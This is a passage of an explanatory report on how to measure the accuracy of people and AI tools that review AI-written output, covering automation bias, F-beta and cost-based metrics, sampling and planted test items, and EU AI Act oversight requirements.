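The Italian translators seem to have treated the highlights as a reason to edit more, while the Dutch translators seem to have treated them as a reason to leave unhighlighted text alone. Sarti and colleagues suggest that cultural factors may play a part. Each group was small, so individual habits could also explain some of the difference.

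To tell whether translators edited highlighted text because it needed editing or because it was highlighted, Sarti and colleagues compared the highlights with edits by translators who had not seen them. One automatic method highlighted words for which the translation model's uncertainty was high. Italian translators who saw these highlights edited 25% of the highlighted text, while those who didn't see them edited only 11% of the same text. For Dutch, the figures were 20% and 22%. Measuring precision by the edits of Italian translators who saw the highlights would have more than doubled the method's score.

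Reviewers' own opinions can't reliably replace such a test. Most translators said the highlights hadn't influenced their editing or helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed. The results for the planted errors suggest that some of these translators were mistaken.

How an AI presents its advice also affects how well people review its output. Jain and colleagues tested ten forms of assistance on sentences their AI fact-checker was unsure about. People relied on the AI too much when they saw its verdict, explanation and confidence. Showing them only search results and quotations helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. But as people gained practice, even this evidence stopped helping, and assistance that steered them towards a verdict made them less accurate. A trial in a reviewer's first week could therefore make an AI assistant look more helpful than it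 is.

Wrong AI suggestions can make people's judgments much less accurate. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms after seeing suggested ratings that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which made the system seem trustworthy, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestions were wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% for inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% for very experienced ones. The radiologists were rating images, not checking AI-written text, so the size of the effect may be different for people reviewing text.

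In a review task, the corresponding danger is that people stop looking for errors the AI hasn't flagged. An overall recall figure can hide this, because the errors the AI finds may outnumber those people no longer notice. A more informative measure is people's recall on just the errors the AI missed, compared with their recall on the same errors when they work without AI help.

The figures in *CARE* allow a rough version of this calculation. The AI failed to flag 43.3% of the omissions, and the clinicians found a little over half of these themselves (22.3% of all omissions). Without AI, they had found about half of all the omissions, so they don't seem to have stopped looking. They also corrected unsupported statements in the summaries about as often when the AI had not flagged them (58%) as when it had (51%). But the clinicians were three researchers testing their own system, and those who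 use such a tool every day may rely on it more.

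## How should missed errors be weighed against false flags?

Reviewer A found eight of 13 errors and raised four false flags, while reviewer B found five and raised none. A has the higher F1, but whether finding three more errors justifies four false flags depends on how much a missed error and a false flag each harm the organisation.

### Changing the weight with F-beta

The F-beta score extends F1 with a number, β, that sets how much recall counts:

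Fβ = (1 + β²) × precision × recall ÷ (β² × precision + recall)

With β = 1, this is F1. Higher values favour recall and lower values favour precision. The usual alternatives are F2 and F0.5.

| Reviewer | Precision | Recall | F0.5 | F1 | F2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| B | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.44 |

B wins on F0.5 and A wins on F2. Piérard, Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck (2025), in *What Is the Optimal Ranking Score Between Precision and Recall?*, give a formula for the β at which two reviewers tie. For A and B:

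β² = (B's hits × A's false flags − A's hits × B's false flags) ÷ (A's hits × B's misses − B's hits × A's misses) = (5 × 4 − 8 × 0) ÷ (8 × 8 − 5 × 5) = 0.51

The reviewers therefore tie at a β of about 0.72. A reviewer with both higher precision and higher recall scores higher at every β.

*Reformulating van Rijsbergen's Fβ metric for weighted binary cross-entropy* (2022) traces the Fβ score to a 1979 book by C. J. van Rijsbergen and explains that β is supposed to make recall β times as important as precision. This is true only in the sense that, when recall is β times as high as precision, the same small gain in either raises the score by the same amount. F2 doesn't mean that a miss is twice as bad as a false flag.

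The choice of β can matter a lot in practice. *CodeReviewBench* (Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) ranked AI code reviewers by how well their suggestions matched the changes programmers later made. The table shows three of the 11 tools.

| Tool | Precision | Recall | Rank on F0.5 | Rank on F1 | Rank on F2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cubic | 76.1% | 46.9% | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Greptile | 72.8% | 37.4% | 2 | 6 | 7 |
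| CodeRabbit | 55.4% | 49.9% | 8 | 2 | 1 |

Across the tools, the F0.5 and F2 rankings had a correlation of only 0.27. (Two of the paper's co-authors work for companies whose tools it scores, including Greptile.)

### Putting a cost on each mistake

An organisation can estimate what a missed error and a false flag each cost, then add up the costs, instead of choosing β. This table shows the totals for A, B and a company that skips the review and so misses all 13 errors.

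| Cost of a miss | Cost of a false flag | A | B | No review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 54 | 80 | 130 |
| 1 | 1 | 9 | 8 | 13 |
| 1 | 3 | 17 | 8 | 13 |

Ferrer (2022), in *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics*, recommends cost over F-beta and suggests dividing the cost by that of the best strategy that ignores the input, such as flagging nothing. A ratio above 1 means the review did more harm than good. In the last row, A's ratio is 17/13, or 1.31, so the company would have been better off without A's review, even if A worked for free. You can't see this from an F-score, because a reviewer who flags nothing scores 0 at every β.

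It is hard to estimate how much worse a miss is than a false flag, but a rough range is often enough. Reviewer A missed three fewer errors than reviewer B but raised four more false flags, so A is the better choice whenever a miss is more than 1.33 times as bad as a false flag. A manager who thinks a miss is five times as bad and one who thinks it is fifty times as bad would both choose A. If the range includes the point where the reviewers tie, the scorer can average each reviewer's weighted errors over the range. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) develop scores of this kind for probability forecasts in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*. They also point out that accuracy treats both mistakes as equally bad, which is rarely a considered choice.

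### Why F1 is not neutral

F1 looks like a fair default because it weighs precision and recall equally, but it doesn't weigh misses and false flags equally. Ferrer rewrites the score as:

1 − Fβ = (β² × misses + false flags) ÷ (β² × errors + flags)

The numerator is a weighted count of mistakes, in which each miss counts β² and each false flag counts 1. The denominator grows with the number of flags. If two reviewers have the same weighted count, the one who flagged more gets the higher score, which Ferrer calls an odd thing to reward. In our example, when both kinds of mistake count 1, A's total is 9 and B's is 8, yet A has the higher F1 because 1 − F1 is 9/25 for A and 8/18 for B.

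F1 also changes the relative cost of a miss depending on how good the reviewer is. As we saw with averaging, a reviewer who wants to maximise pooled F1 should flag anything whose chance of being an error is more than half their F1. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, prove this rule for the best F1 that a classifier can achieve. It implies that one miss is as bad as (2 − F1) ÷ F1 false flags:

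| Best achievable F1 | Flag if the chance of an error exceeds | False flags as bad as one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 45% | 1.2 |
| 0.64 | 32% | 2.1 |
| 0.20 | 10% | 9.0 |

The threshold is never above 50%, so F1 never treats a false flag as worse than a miss. F1 also encourages the weakest reviewers to flag most freely. Lipton and colleagues show that a reviewer who can't tell errors from sound text at all would maximise their expected F1 by flagging everything. A wrong dose is just as dangerous when the reviewer is less skilled, so there is no good reason for the weight of a miss relative to a false flag to depend on the reviewer's skill.

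Choosing another β doesn't fix the problem, since the threshold is then Fβ ÷ (1 + β²), which still depends on the reviewer's score. *Indirectly Supervised English Sentence Break Prediction Using Paragraph Break Probability Estimates* (2021), a paper on finding where sentences end, rejects F1 because F1 penalises misses more than false positives. The paper also shows that the β needed to penalise them equally depends on how many mistakes the program makes.

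Piérard and colleagues add that the balance between missed errors and false flags shifts with the share of reports that are flawed. Reviewer G flags 80% of flawed reports and 10% of sound ones, while reviewer J flags 90% and 20%. F2 ranks J higher when more than about 15% of the reports are flawed and G higher when fewer are. As errors become very rare, every F-beta score ranks reviewers by precision alone. If 10 of 1,000 reports are flawed, J catches one more of them than G and raises 99 more false flags. Catching that extra error is not worth the false flags if it is a typing error but may be if it is a fatal drug interaction, and F2 ranks G higher in both cases.

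### When is a flag worth raising?

Costs can also tell a reviewer what to do with a single doubtful passage. OpenAI has an AI code reviewer that checks every change its programmers propose. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, want it to raise the issues that maximise:

value of a flag = p × S − V − (1 − p) × F

Here p is the probability that the flag is right, S is what a correct flag saves, V is the cost of checking it and F is the harm done by a false alarm. Someone has to check every flag, so V doesn't depend on p. A flag is worth raising if its value is above zero, which gives a threshold:

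p × S − V − F + p × F > 0

p × (S + F) > V + F

p > (V + F) ÷ (S + F)

Suppose a correct flag saves 60 minutes, checking any flag takes 5, and a false alarm wastes another 10. A flag is then worth raising if p, the probability that it is correct, is above 15/70, or about 0.21. The next table uses other invented figures, in minutes.

| Possible error | S | V | F | Flag if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
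| Ordinary bug | 60 | 5 | 10 | 0.21 |
| Ordinary bug that is slow to check | 60 | 30 | 10 | 0.57 |
| Bug that would take 50 hours to put right | 3,000 | 5 | 10 | 0.005 |
| Typing error in private notes | 2 | 5 | 10 | Never worth raising |

The last row shows why a correct comment can be a bad one. Trębacz and colleagues give a similar example, a typo in a code comment in someone's personal research notebook. The second row matters because checking a comment can take much longer than expected. In a talk also called *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz recalls dismissing comments from the reviewer and discovering only after an hour's work that they were right.

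This rule is about the time of the person who receives the flag, so it applies equally to flags from human reviewers. But a human reviewer can often check a doubtful passage before flagging it, and may do so faster than the recipient could.

The same arithmetic gives the value of a whole review. With the figures for an ordinary bug, A's review is worth 8 × 60 − 12 × 5 − 4 × 10 = 380 minutes, and B's is worth 5 × 60 − 5 × 5 = 275 minutes. B's review would be worth more if a correct flag saved less than 25 minutes.

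People who can't say how much worse a miss is than a false flag may still be able to say how likely an error must be before they want it flagged. Medical researchers use this idea in decision curve analysis. In an example from *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, a man would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20%. He treats a missed cancer as four times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy, because the odds against cancer at his threshold are 80 to 20. Likewise, an editor who wants a passage flagged only if it has at least a 10% chance of being wrong treats a miss as nine times as bad as a false flag.

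The threshold for p doesn't depend on how common errors are, but the amount of evidence needed to reach it does. Peh and colleagues give a formula for this from signal detection theory. If we count only the costs of mistakes, it becomes:

required strength of evidence = (sound items ÷ flawed items) × (cost of a false flag ÷ cost of a miss)

Strength of evidence is how many times more likely the reviewer's impression would be if the item were flawed than if it were sound. In the standard model, the best criterion c is the natural logarithm of the strength required to flag an item, divided by d'. Suppose a miss is four times as bad as a false flag. When 20% of reports are flawed, the required strength is 1, G's best c is 0 and the hit rate is 0.86. When 5% are flawed, the required strength rises to 4.75, the best c is 0.73 and the hit rate falls to 0.63.

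So people's reluctance to flag when errors are rare can be at least partly reasonable. But if a miss is 19 times as bad as a false flag, G's best criterion c is 0 even when only 5% of reports are flawed, and raising it would be a mistake.

### The case for putting precision first

Trębacz and colleagues prioritized precision over recall because people stop using tools that are slow or noisy. They accepted "modestly reduced recall in exchange for high signal quality and developer trust".

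A reviewer that finds fewer errors could still lead to more being fixed if it raises fewer false flags. Suppose one reviewer finds 80% of the errors but raises so many false flags that programmers read only 40% of its comments. Another finds 50%, and programmers read 90% of its comments. If programmers read comments without regard to which are correct, they see 32% of the errors with the first reviewer and 45% with the second.

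Some AI reviewers raise so many false flags that this is a serious concern. *OpenCodeReview* (2026) compares its own system with Anthropic's Claude Code. Its system had a precision of 25% to 38% and a recall of 12% to 20%. With two of the underlying models, Claude Code had a higher recall, 23% to 29%, but a precision of only 7% to 8%. At the midpoints of these ranges, Claude Code raised about 29 more comments that didn't match the answer key for each additional defect it found. Some of those comments may have been correct but missing from the key.

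The argument depends on how quickly people lose patience, which Trębacz and colleagues don't measure. Zhang and colleagues found that tools that comment more find more of the issues programmers fix, but also make more suggestions programmers ignore. Both results would occur even if programmers judged every comment on its merits, so they don't show that unhelpful comments make programmers overlook good ones.

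This argument is also weaker for human reviewers, who raised few false flags and missed many errors in the studies described earlier. Telling them to flag only what they are sure of would prevent few false flags and make them miss more errors.

### The case for putting recall first

A missed error can do irreversible harm, for example if a patient takes the wrong dose. A false flag usually wastes some time, and someone can dismiss it later. In the table of thresholds, a bug that would take 50 hours to fix was worth flagging at a probability of 0.5%. A reviewer who reports only likely errors would leave it out.

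A second step can then remove the false flags. *Leveraging What's Overfixed* (2025) tests this on grammatical errors. It has a large language model make too many corrections, then uses smaller models to filter them. On one test set, filtering raised precision from 51.9% to 78.0% and reduced recall from 69.4% to 67.8%. On another, it raised precision from 55.1% to 69.5% but reduced recall from 57.9% to 51.9%. The order matters because a filter can't find an error that the first step missed.

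OpenAI puts recall first when no person has to read the flags. When it trains models to write code, automated checks judge their output, and Trębacz and colleagues accept that these checks may be over-sensitive. They put precision first for the reviewer that programmers see. The threshold formula helps explain the difference. During training, V is close to zero because nobody checks each flag by hand. With S = 60 and F = 10, reducing V from 5 to 0 lowers the threshold from 0.21 to 0.14. Checks used in training can also draw on extra information about the task, whereas the deployed reviewer often has to guess what the programmer intended.

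False alarms can still do harm in training. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model trained to pass an over-sensitive check may start to write overly cautious or stylised code, so they train the reviewer that people use as a separate task.

### Two fields that chose differently

Researchers who build grammar correction programs usually report F0.5. *Neural Grammatical Error Correction for Romanian* (2026) gives the usual reason, which is that a program should suggest a correction only when it is quite sure, and that missing an error matters less. Staruch and Graliński (2026), in *Precision–Recall Trade-off on the Inference Level for LLMs in Grammatical Error Correction*, explain that a wrong correction can teach a language learner something false. But they think a program for native speakers should find as many errors as possible, since most of those speakers' errors are oversights. By that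 reasoning, F0.5 suits programs for language learners but not programs for native speakers.

The choice of F0.5 affects which programs look good. In *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections* (2026), language models asked only to correct a text had high recall and poor precision. Telling them to make as few changes as possible raised F0.5 by 1.1 to 10.9 points for six of seven models, but reduced recall by 6 to 22 points. Under a score that favoured recall, the same instruction might have appeared to make the models worse.

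F0.5 can also hide large differences in precision. Staruch and Graliński adjusted a setting that controls how likely a model is to reuse words from the original text. In one test on Ukrainian, precision rose by 5.7 points, but recall fell, so F0.5 rose by only 0.7.

Lawyers who search for documents to hand over in a lawsuit tend to emphasise recall, because a missing document could matter to the case. Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, re-examined a test of two methods on 45,004 documents about the opioid industry. One was a generative AI tool, and the other was an older machine-learning tool whose selections junior lawyers then checked. An expert judged a random sample of 1,000 documents and found 73 relevant. We calculated the counts and F-scores from the published percentages.

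| Method | Relevant documents found | Irrelevant documents included | Recall | Precision | F1 | F2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI | 64 | 160 | 87.7% | 28.6% | 0.43 | 0.62 |
| Machine learning and lawyers | 47 | 73 | 64.4% | 39.2% | 0.49 | 0.57 |

The generative AI tool found 17 more relevant documents but also included 87 more irrelevant ones. On these figures, it is the better method if missing a relevant document is more than about five times as bad as including an irrelevant one. Cormack and Grossman don't propose a single recall target for every case. The legal principle of proportionality requires lawyers to weigh completeness against cost, burden, risk and delay, so a sensible target for a large lawsuit may be excessive for a small one.

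The comparison also shows a weakness in the argument that someone can dismiss false flags later. The machine-learning tool alone had a recall of 97.2%, and most of the loss came when the junior lawyers checked its selections. When the same lawyers made the final decision on the generative tool's selections, its recall fell to 59.5%, because they rejected 34% of the documents that the expert considered relevant. This may reflect different ideas of relevance more than carelessness, but the lawyers' check still removed much of what the tool had found.

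Recall targets are harder to apply to AI-written text than to document review. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) points out that document review starts with a fixed set of documents, so lawyers can check a sample to estimate how many relevant ones they missed. An AI-written brief has no such set, so an organisation can hold human reviewers to a recall target only where it has an answer key, for example on test items with planted errors.

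### Recall at a fixed precision

A scorer can avoid choosing a weight by fixing one measure and comparing reviewers on the other. For example, an organisation might decide that at least 80% of flags must be right and then compare recall. This requires reviewers to rate their confidence in each flag, so that the scorer can leave out the ones they were least sure of. The table uses A's ratings from the earlier example.

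| Flags counted | Precision | Recall | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: certain | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| A: certain and probable | 0.88 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| A: all | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| B: all | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.76 |

At a precision of at least 0.80, A's recall is 0.54 and B's is 0.38. A is now ahead even on F0.5, where B scored higher when we counted all of A's flags. An organisation that employs A and dislikes false flags may only need to ask A to leave out the merely possible errors. The organisation should choose the minimum precision before it sees the scores, because B wins if every flag has to be right.

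### Fixed time and the whole curve

If someone has time to check only a set number of flags, the scorer can compare how many of each reviewer's most confident flags are right. Flores and colleagues show that precision and recall then rank reviewers in the same order, because each reviewer is scored on the same number of flags. A's first five flags would include four or five hits, depending on which probable flag came fifth, and B's would include five.

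A reviewer can also raise recall by working longer, so the comparison is fairer if everyone gets the same 30 minutes per report. If the review tool records when each flag was raised, the scorer can also calculate recall after 10 and 20 minutes. Trębacz and colleagues similarly varied how much computation their AI reviewer could use. Even with a small budget, it found a large share of the known serious issues, and more computation mainly reduced false alarms. At low budgets, recall fell faster for AI-written code than for code written by people. The test covered only issues that people had already confirmed, so it didn't measure whether any new findings were right.

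When different users have different costs, the whole curve of precision against recall, like the one for CriticGPT, is the most useful result. A reviewer whose curve is higher everywhere is better whatever the costs, but if the curves cross, the choice depends on the costs. Cormack and Grossman use a related plot, the gain curve, which shows how many relevant documents lawyers have found after reading a given number. When its slope falls to 0.05, lawyers must read about 20 more documents to find another relevant one, and they can decide whether that is still worth the expense.

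OpenAI's programmers can move their AI reviewer along its precision-recall curve by telling it to report only critical and certain problems or to share as many findings as possible. Letting it see the whole code repository and run the code improved both precision and recall. Programmers elsewhere also try to improve both. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports a survey in which 55% gave AI reviewers instructions specific to their project or team, and 46% gave them access to further code or documentation. Human reviewers may also improve on both measures if they can see the sources behind an AI-written report, and an organisation could test this by plotting their curves with and without those sources.

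## How can review be scored in live use, where nobody has the answer key?

In daily work, nobody has listed the errors in an AI-written report before the reviewer reads it. An organisation can easily count flags, edits and complaints, but these counts don't show how many errors the reviewer missed. To estimate recall, it has to re-check items that the reviewer passed or slip items with known errors into the queue.

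| Measure | What it estimates | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Share of flags that people act on | Precision, roughly | People act on some false flags and ignore some correct ones |
| Override or edit rate | How often reviewers disagree with the AI | Whether they were right to |
| Errors that surface later | Part of what reviewers missed | Errors that nobody notices |
| Expert re-check of a random sample of passed items | Flawed items missed, and so recall | Errors that the expert misses too |
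| Test items in ordinary work | Recall on the planted errors | Real errors may be harder to find |

### Flags that people act on

OpenAI tracks how often programmers change their code after a comment from its automated reviewer. Trębacz and colleagues report that programmers did so after 52.7% of comments. The share was 46% when OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had written the entire change and 53% when a person had written it. An organisation can calculate the same share for flags from human reviewers.

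Acting on a comment doesn't prove that the comment was right. A programmer may change correct code because that is quicker than arguing, or because a wrong comment sounds convincing. The Italian translators mentioned earlier edited more than twice as much of the same text when they saw it highlighted. People also ignore correct comments, perhaps because the problem is trivial or they have abandoned the change. The table shows three invented cases in which programmers act on 53 of 100 comments.

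| Correct comments | Share of correct comments acted on | Share of false comments acted on | Comments acted on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 95% | 25% | 53 |
| 60 | 75% | 20% | 53 |
| 80 | 65% | 5% | 53 |

Precision could therefore be 0.40, 0.60 or 0.80. The gap between 46% and 53% is just as hard to interpret, because the reviewer may be less precise on AI-written code, or people may care less about code they didn't write. Trębacz and colleagues take the similar figures as a sign that the reviewer works about as well on both kinds of change, but they acknowledge that the two kinds differ. Programmers also often used Codex to respond to the comments, so some decisions to act may have depended more on an AI than on a person.

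An expert can estimate precision by judging a random sample of flags. If 60 of 100 sampled flags are right, estimated precision is 0.60, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.50 to 0.69.

Even a reliable precision figure doesn't show how high recall is. Grossman and Cormack (2020), in *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery*, describe a 1985 study in which lawyers and paralegals searched for documents about a train accident until they believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant ones. On average they had found 20%, although their precision was 79%. Grossman and Cormack warn that people often mistake high precision for a sign of high recall.

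### Override rates

An override rate is the share of AI outputs that reviewers reject or change. VioGén is a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. Police officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases, according to an audit cited in the EDPS's *TechDispatch #2/2025*. The low override rate could mean that the system is good or that the officers rarely question it.

The override rate depends on the AI as well as on the reviewer:

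override rate = recall × share of outputs that are wrong + false-alarm rate × share of outputs that are right

Suppose an AI is wrong in 5% of cases. Officers who override exactly those cases and officers who override a random 5% of cases both have an override rate of 5%, but the first group has a recall of 1.00 and the second has a recall of 0.05.

The formula sets an upper limit on recall if we know from another source how often the AI is wrong. If it is wrong in 20% of cases and people override only 5% of all cases, they catch at most a quarter of the wrong outputs.

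### Errors that surface later

Some missed errors come to light when a customer complains, a program crashes or a colleague undoes a change. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer set out in June 2025 to double engineers' output with AI within a year. By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 code changes a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025.

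Over the same period, the number of changes per reviewer doubled, and the share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share on which a human reviewer commented fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review grew from about 19% of changes to 84%.

Yet reverts, which are changes that undo an earlier one, declined slightly as a share of all changes. He et al. conclude only that quality didn't suddenly drop, not that the thinner review did no harm. They warn that reverts miss many defects.

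One problem with the revert rate is that it can fall while reverts increase, if the number of changes grows faster. He et al. estimate that, at the level of AI use in April 2026, a developer produced 1.8 times as many changes as before and 1.4 times as many reverts. A team that used to make 1,000 changes, including 20 reverts, would now make 1,800, including 28 reverts. Its revert rate would fall from 2.0% to 1.6%, despite the eight additional reverts.

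A more basic problem is that the rate of late errors combines three things:

share of outputs with a late error = share that are flawed × (1 − recall) × share of missed errors that surface

The revert rate can stay flat while review gets much worse. Suppose 10% of changes are flawed, reviewers catch 60% of those, and half of the ones they miss are later found and reverted. Then 2% of all changes are reverted. If a better AI halves the share of flawed changes to 5% but recall falls to 20%, the revert rate is still 2%. A sudden rise in reverts is still worth investigating.

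He and colleagues also found that in the 7 or 14 days after a change labelled as AI-written, its author was about as likely to submit a bug fix to the same code repository as to submit a new feature. This is weak evidence, because they couldn't link the fixes to particular files. Trębacz and colleagues report that fewer changes at OpenAI now need a later bug fix, but they give no figures, and better AI-written code could have the same effect as better review.

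Errors that surface after review are even less useful for scoring it where mistakes stay hidden. Unlike a program that crashes, a clinical note that omits an allergy may never cause a visible problem, or may cause one that nobody traces to the note.

### Re-checking a sample of what reviewers passed

Suppose reviewers caught 300 flawed items and passed 10,000 others. An expert re-checks 200 of the passed items, chosen at random, and finds 4 flawed.

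flawed items passed ≈ 10,000 × 4 ÷ 200 = 200

item-level recall ≈ 300 ÷ (300 + 200) = 0.60

The estimate is rough because the sample contains only four flawed items. Wilson's formula gives an interval of 0.8% to 5.0% for the share of passed items that are flawed, or 78 to 503 items, so recall could be anywhere from 0.37 to 0.79. If the expert re-checked 1,000 items and found 20 flawed, the interval for recall would narrow to 0.49 to 0.70. Even if the expert found no flawed items among 200, recall could still be as low as 0.61.

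In an elusion test, lawyers check a sample of the documents they discarded to estimate elusion, the share of discarded documents that are relevant. *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR*, from ACEDS, an association of specialists in electronic legal documents, gives an example in which a sample of 1,078 discarded documents contains three relevant ones. This implies that the lawyers missed between 60 and 810 relevant documents, so their recall was between 83% and 99%.

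A low elusion rate doesn't by itself show that review is working. Grossman and Cormack point out that if 1% of documents are relevant and a reviewer discards everything, elusion is only 1% but recall is 0. In our example, 2% of the passed items were flawed, compared with 4.9% (500 of 10,300) if there had been no review.

The estimate also depends on whether the 300 caught items were flawed. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* warns that sampling only the discarded documents can overestimate recall. If an expert judged 60 of the 300 flags false, recall would be 240 ÷ 440, or 0.55.

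Grossman and Cormack therefore recommend sampling every group of documents and mixing the samples together, so the expert who judges them doesn't know what the reviewers decided. They consider mixing essential because even a well-meaning expert judges a document differently after learning which group it came from. For a typical case, they suggest sampling 400 documents that the reviewers selected, 400 that the reviewers rejected and 1,600 that software excluded before anyone read them. The last group needs the largest sample because relevant documents are rare in it.

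The same approach works where some AI output skips human review, as about a third of changes did at the company that He and colleagues studied. If people see 68% of the flawed changes and catch 60% of those, they catch 41% of all flawed changes. A sample of only the reviewed changes would put that figure at about 60%.

Experts overlook errors too. If the expert in our example notices only 70% of flawed items, about 286 slipped through instead of 200, and recall is 0.51.

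An organisation can get more from the same effort by re-checking risky items more often, which the EDPS also recommends, but it then has to weight the results by group size. Suppose 2,000 of the 10,000 passed items are complex and 8,000 are simple. An expert re-checks 100 of each and finds flaws in six of the complex items and one of the simple ones. The correct estimate is 2,000 × 6% + 8,000 × 1% = 200 flawed items. Pooling the two samples would give 3.5% of 10,000, or 350 flawed items, and a recall of 0.46 instead of 0.60.

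The EDPS notes that sampling usually happens after a decision has taken effect, when someone may already have suffered harm, and that people whose cases aren't sampled get no correction. Re-checking sampled items before release would avoid the delay, but it still wouldn't help those people.

### Slipping test items into ordinary work

Airport security uses Threat Image Projection. As the EDPS describes it, the software inserts realistic images of fictional threats into X-ray scans at unpredictable moments and immediately shows screeners whether they caught or missed them. An organisation could do the same with AI-written clinical notes by adding a few that contain a known error to the ones being reviewed.

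Test items give a more precise estimate of recall than the same number of re-checks. If reviewers catch 42 of 60 test items, recall is 0.70, with an interval from 0.57 to 0.80. The re-check of 200 passed items produced a much wider interval because 196 of those items had no error.

The result applies only to the planted errors, however, and real ones may be harder to find. Test items can also make people quicker to flag, as in the earlier experiment with blood cells. If 1% of ordinary items are flawed, adding one test item for every 100 roughly doubles the share of flawed items that reviewers see. An organisation that wants to measure normal review should therefore keep test items rare, even though collecting enough results will then take longer.

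Reviewers may also learn to recognise the tests. Suppose they would normally catch 60% of such errors but can identify half of the test items, perhaps because the patient's name isn't in the hospital's records. They catch all the items they recognise and 60% of the others, so their measured recall is 0.80. Test items based on real errors from past work are harder to recognise than ones written from scratch. Adding test items without errors lets evaluators count false flags as well.

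If recall is 0.90 on test items but only 0.60 when estimated from re-checks, the test items are probably too easy or too recognisable. This comparison is reliable only if the re-check sample is large enough.

A planted wrong dose could reach a patient, a risk that doesn't arise with fictional weapons that exist only on an airport scanner's screen. The review system therefore has to withhold every test item from use, whether or not the reviewer catches the error.

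### What happens when a measure becomes a target

People change how they work when their pay or standing depends on a number. For example, if reviewers must flag ten of every 100 reports and the AI improves until only four are flawed, at least six of the ten flagged reports will be sound.

Rewarding precision alone has the opposite effect. Reviewer A in the earlier example could reach a precision of 1.00 by raising only the flags A was certain about, but would then find half as many errors. Rewarding reviewers for the share of their flags that people act on encourages them to suggest changes that are easy to accept.

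Targets for speed can undermine review. The EDPS gives the example of Robodebt, an automated system that Australia used from 2016 to 2019 to recover welfare payments. Staff were supposed to check the debt notices, but many processed them without proper review, partly because performance targets put volume ahead of accuracy.

A target can also do damage without anyone cheating. He and colleagues checked whether developers had split their work into smaller pieces to reach the company's goal, and found that the median change had instead grown from 35 lines to 61. But the company measured success by the number of merged changes, which didn't reflect the decline in human review. He and colleagues recommend setting targets for the coverage and depth of review as well as for output. Coverage alone would be easy to fake, since people at the company already approved about half of all changes without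 writing a comment.

Random re-checks are harder to game if someone draws the sample after the reviewers have finished. But they are a poor basis for individual bonuses. If ten reviewers share the 200 re-checked items in our example, each has about 20, and the four flawed items belong to at most four people. At least six reviewers would appear to have missed nothing, which could easily be luck.

### What regulators ask for

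Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) reproduces the full text. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, detect anomalies, interpret its output correctly, override it, stop it, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The oversight must be proportionate to the risk. Article 14 doesn't set a minimum recall or any other measure of how many errors people should detect.

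It comes closest to setting a number in its rule for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for areas such as law enforcement and border control. The rule sets no standard for how well these reviewers must perform.

These requirements don't apply yet. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the EU postponed them this year, partly because the technical standards were late. The requirements now take effect on December 2, 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act lists, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery.

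The standards matter because a system that meets them is legally presumed to comply with the corresponding requirements. By October 2026, only one of the standards for high-risk systems had been published, the one on quality management. The one on human oversight is still a draft. The German standards body DIN published an English version, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), in August and lists October 7 as the end of the public comment period. The draft has clauses on retrospective review, overload and testing for automation bias. None of its clause headings mentions a detection rate, although one would fit naturally in the clause on testing.

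The EDPS is more specific about methods in its guidance, recommending regular external audits, sampling, a second reviewer for critical decisions and simulated anomalies to test whether people are paying attention. It also calls for standard metrics of how well human oversight detects and corrects errors, but doesn't propose any. The EDPS doesn't claim to interpret the law in this guidance.

Langer, Lazar and Baum expect compliance tests to fall between checklists and experiments. A checklist might cover whether overseers have had training and a warning about automation bias, and whether the system has a stop button. A company could tick every box even if its overseers caught no wrong outputs. An experiment would measure whether overseers detect wrong outputs, but it costs more, requires expertise and may need repeating whenever the AI or the staff change.

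Before the EU adopted the Act, an opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine argued that the Act should require randomised trials of human oversight for high-risk systems, and that nobody should deploy a system whose biases overseers can't prevent. Article 14 doesn't require such trials. Langer, Lazar and Baum suggest, as a compromise, that an organisation start with a checklist and run an empirical test if the results are unclear. Re-checks and test items could supply some of the empirical evidence from ordinary work, at a lower cost than a separate experiment.
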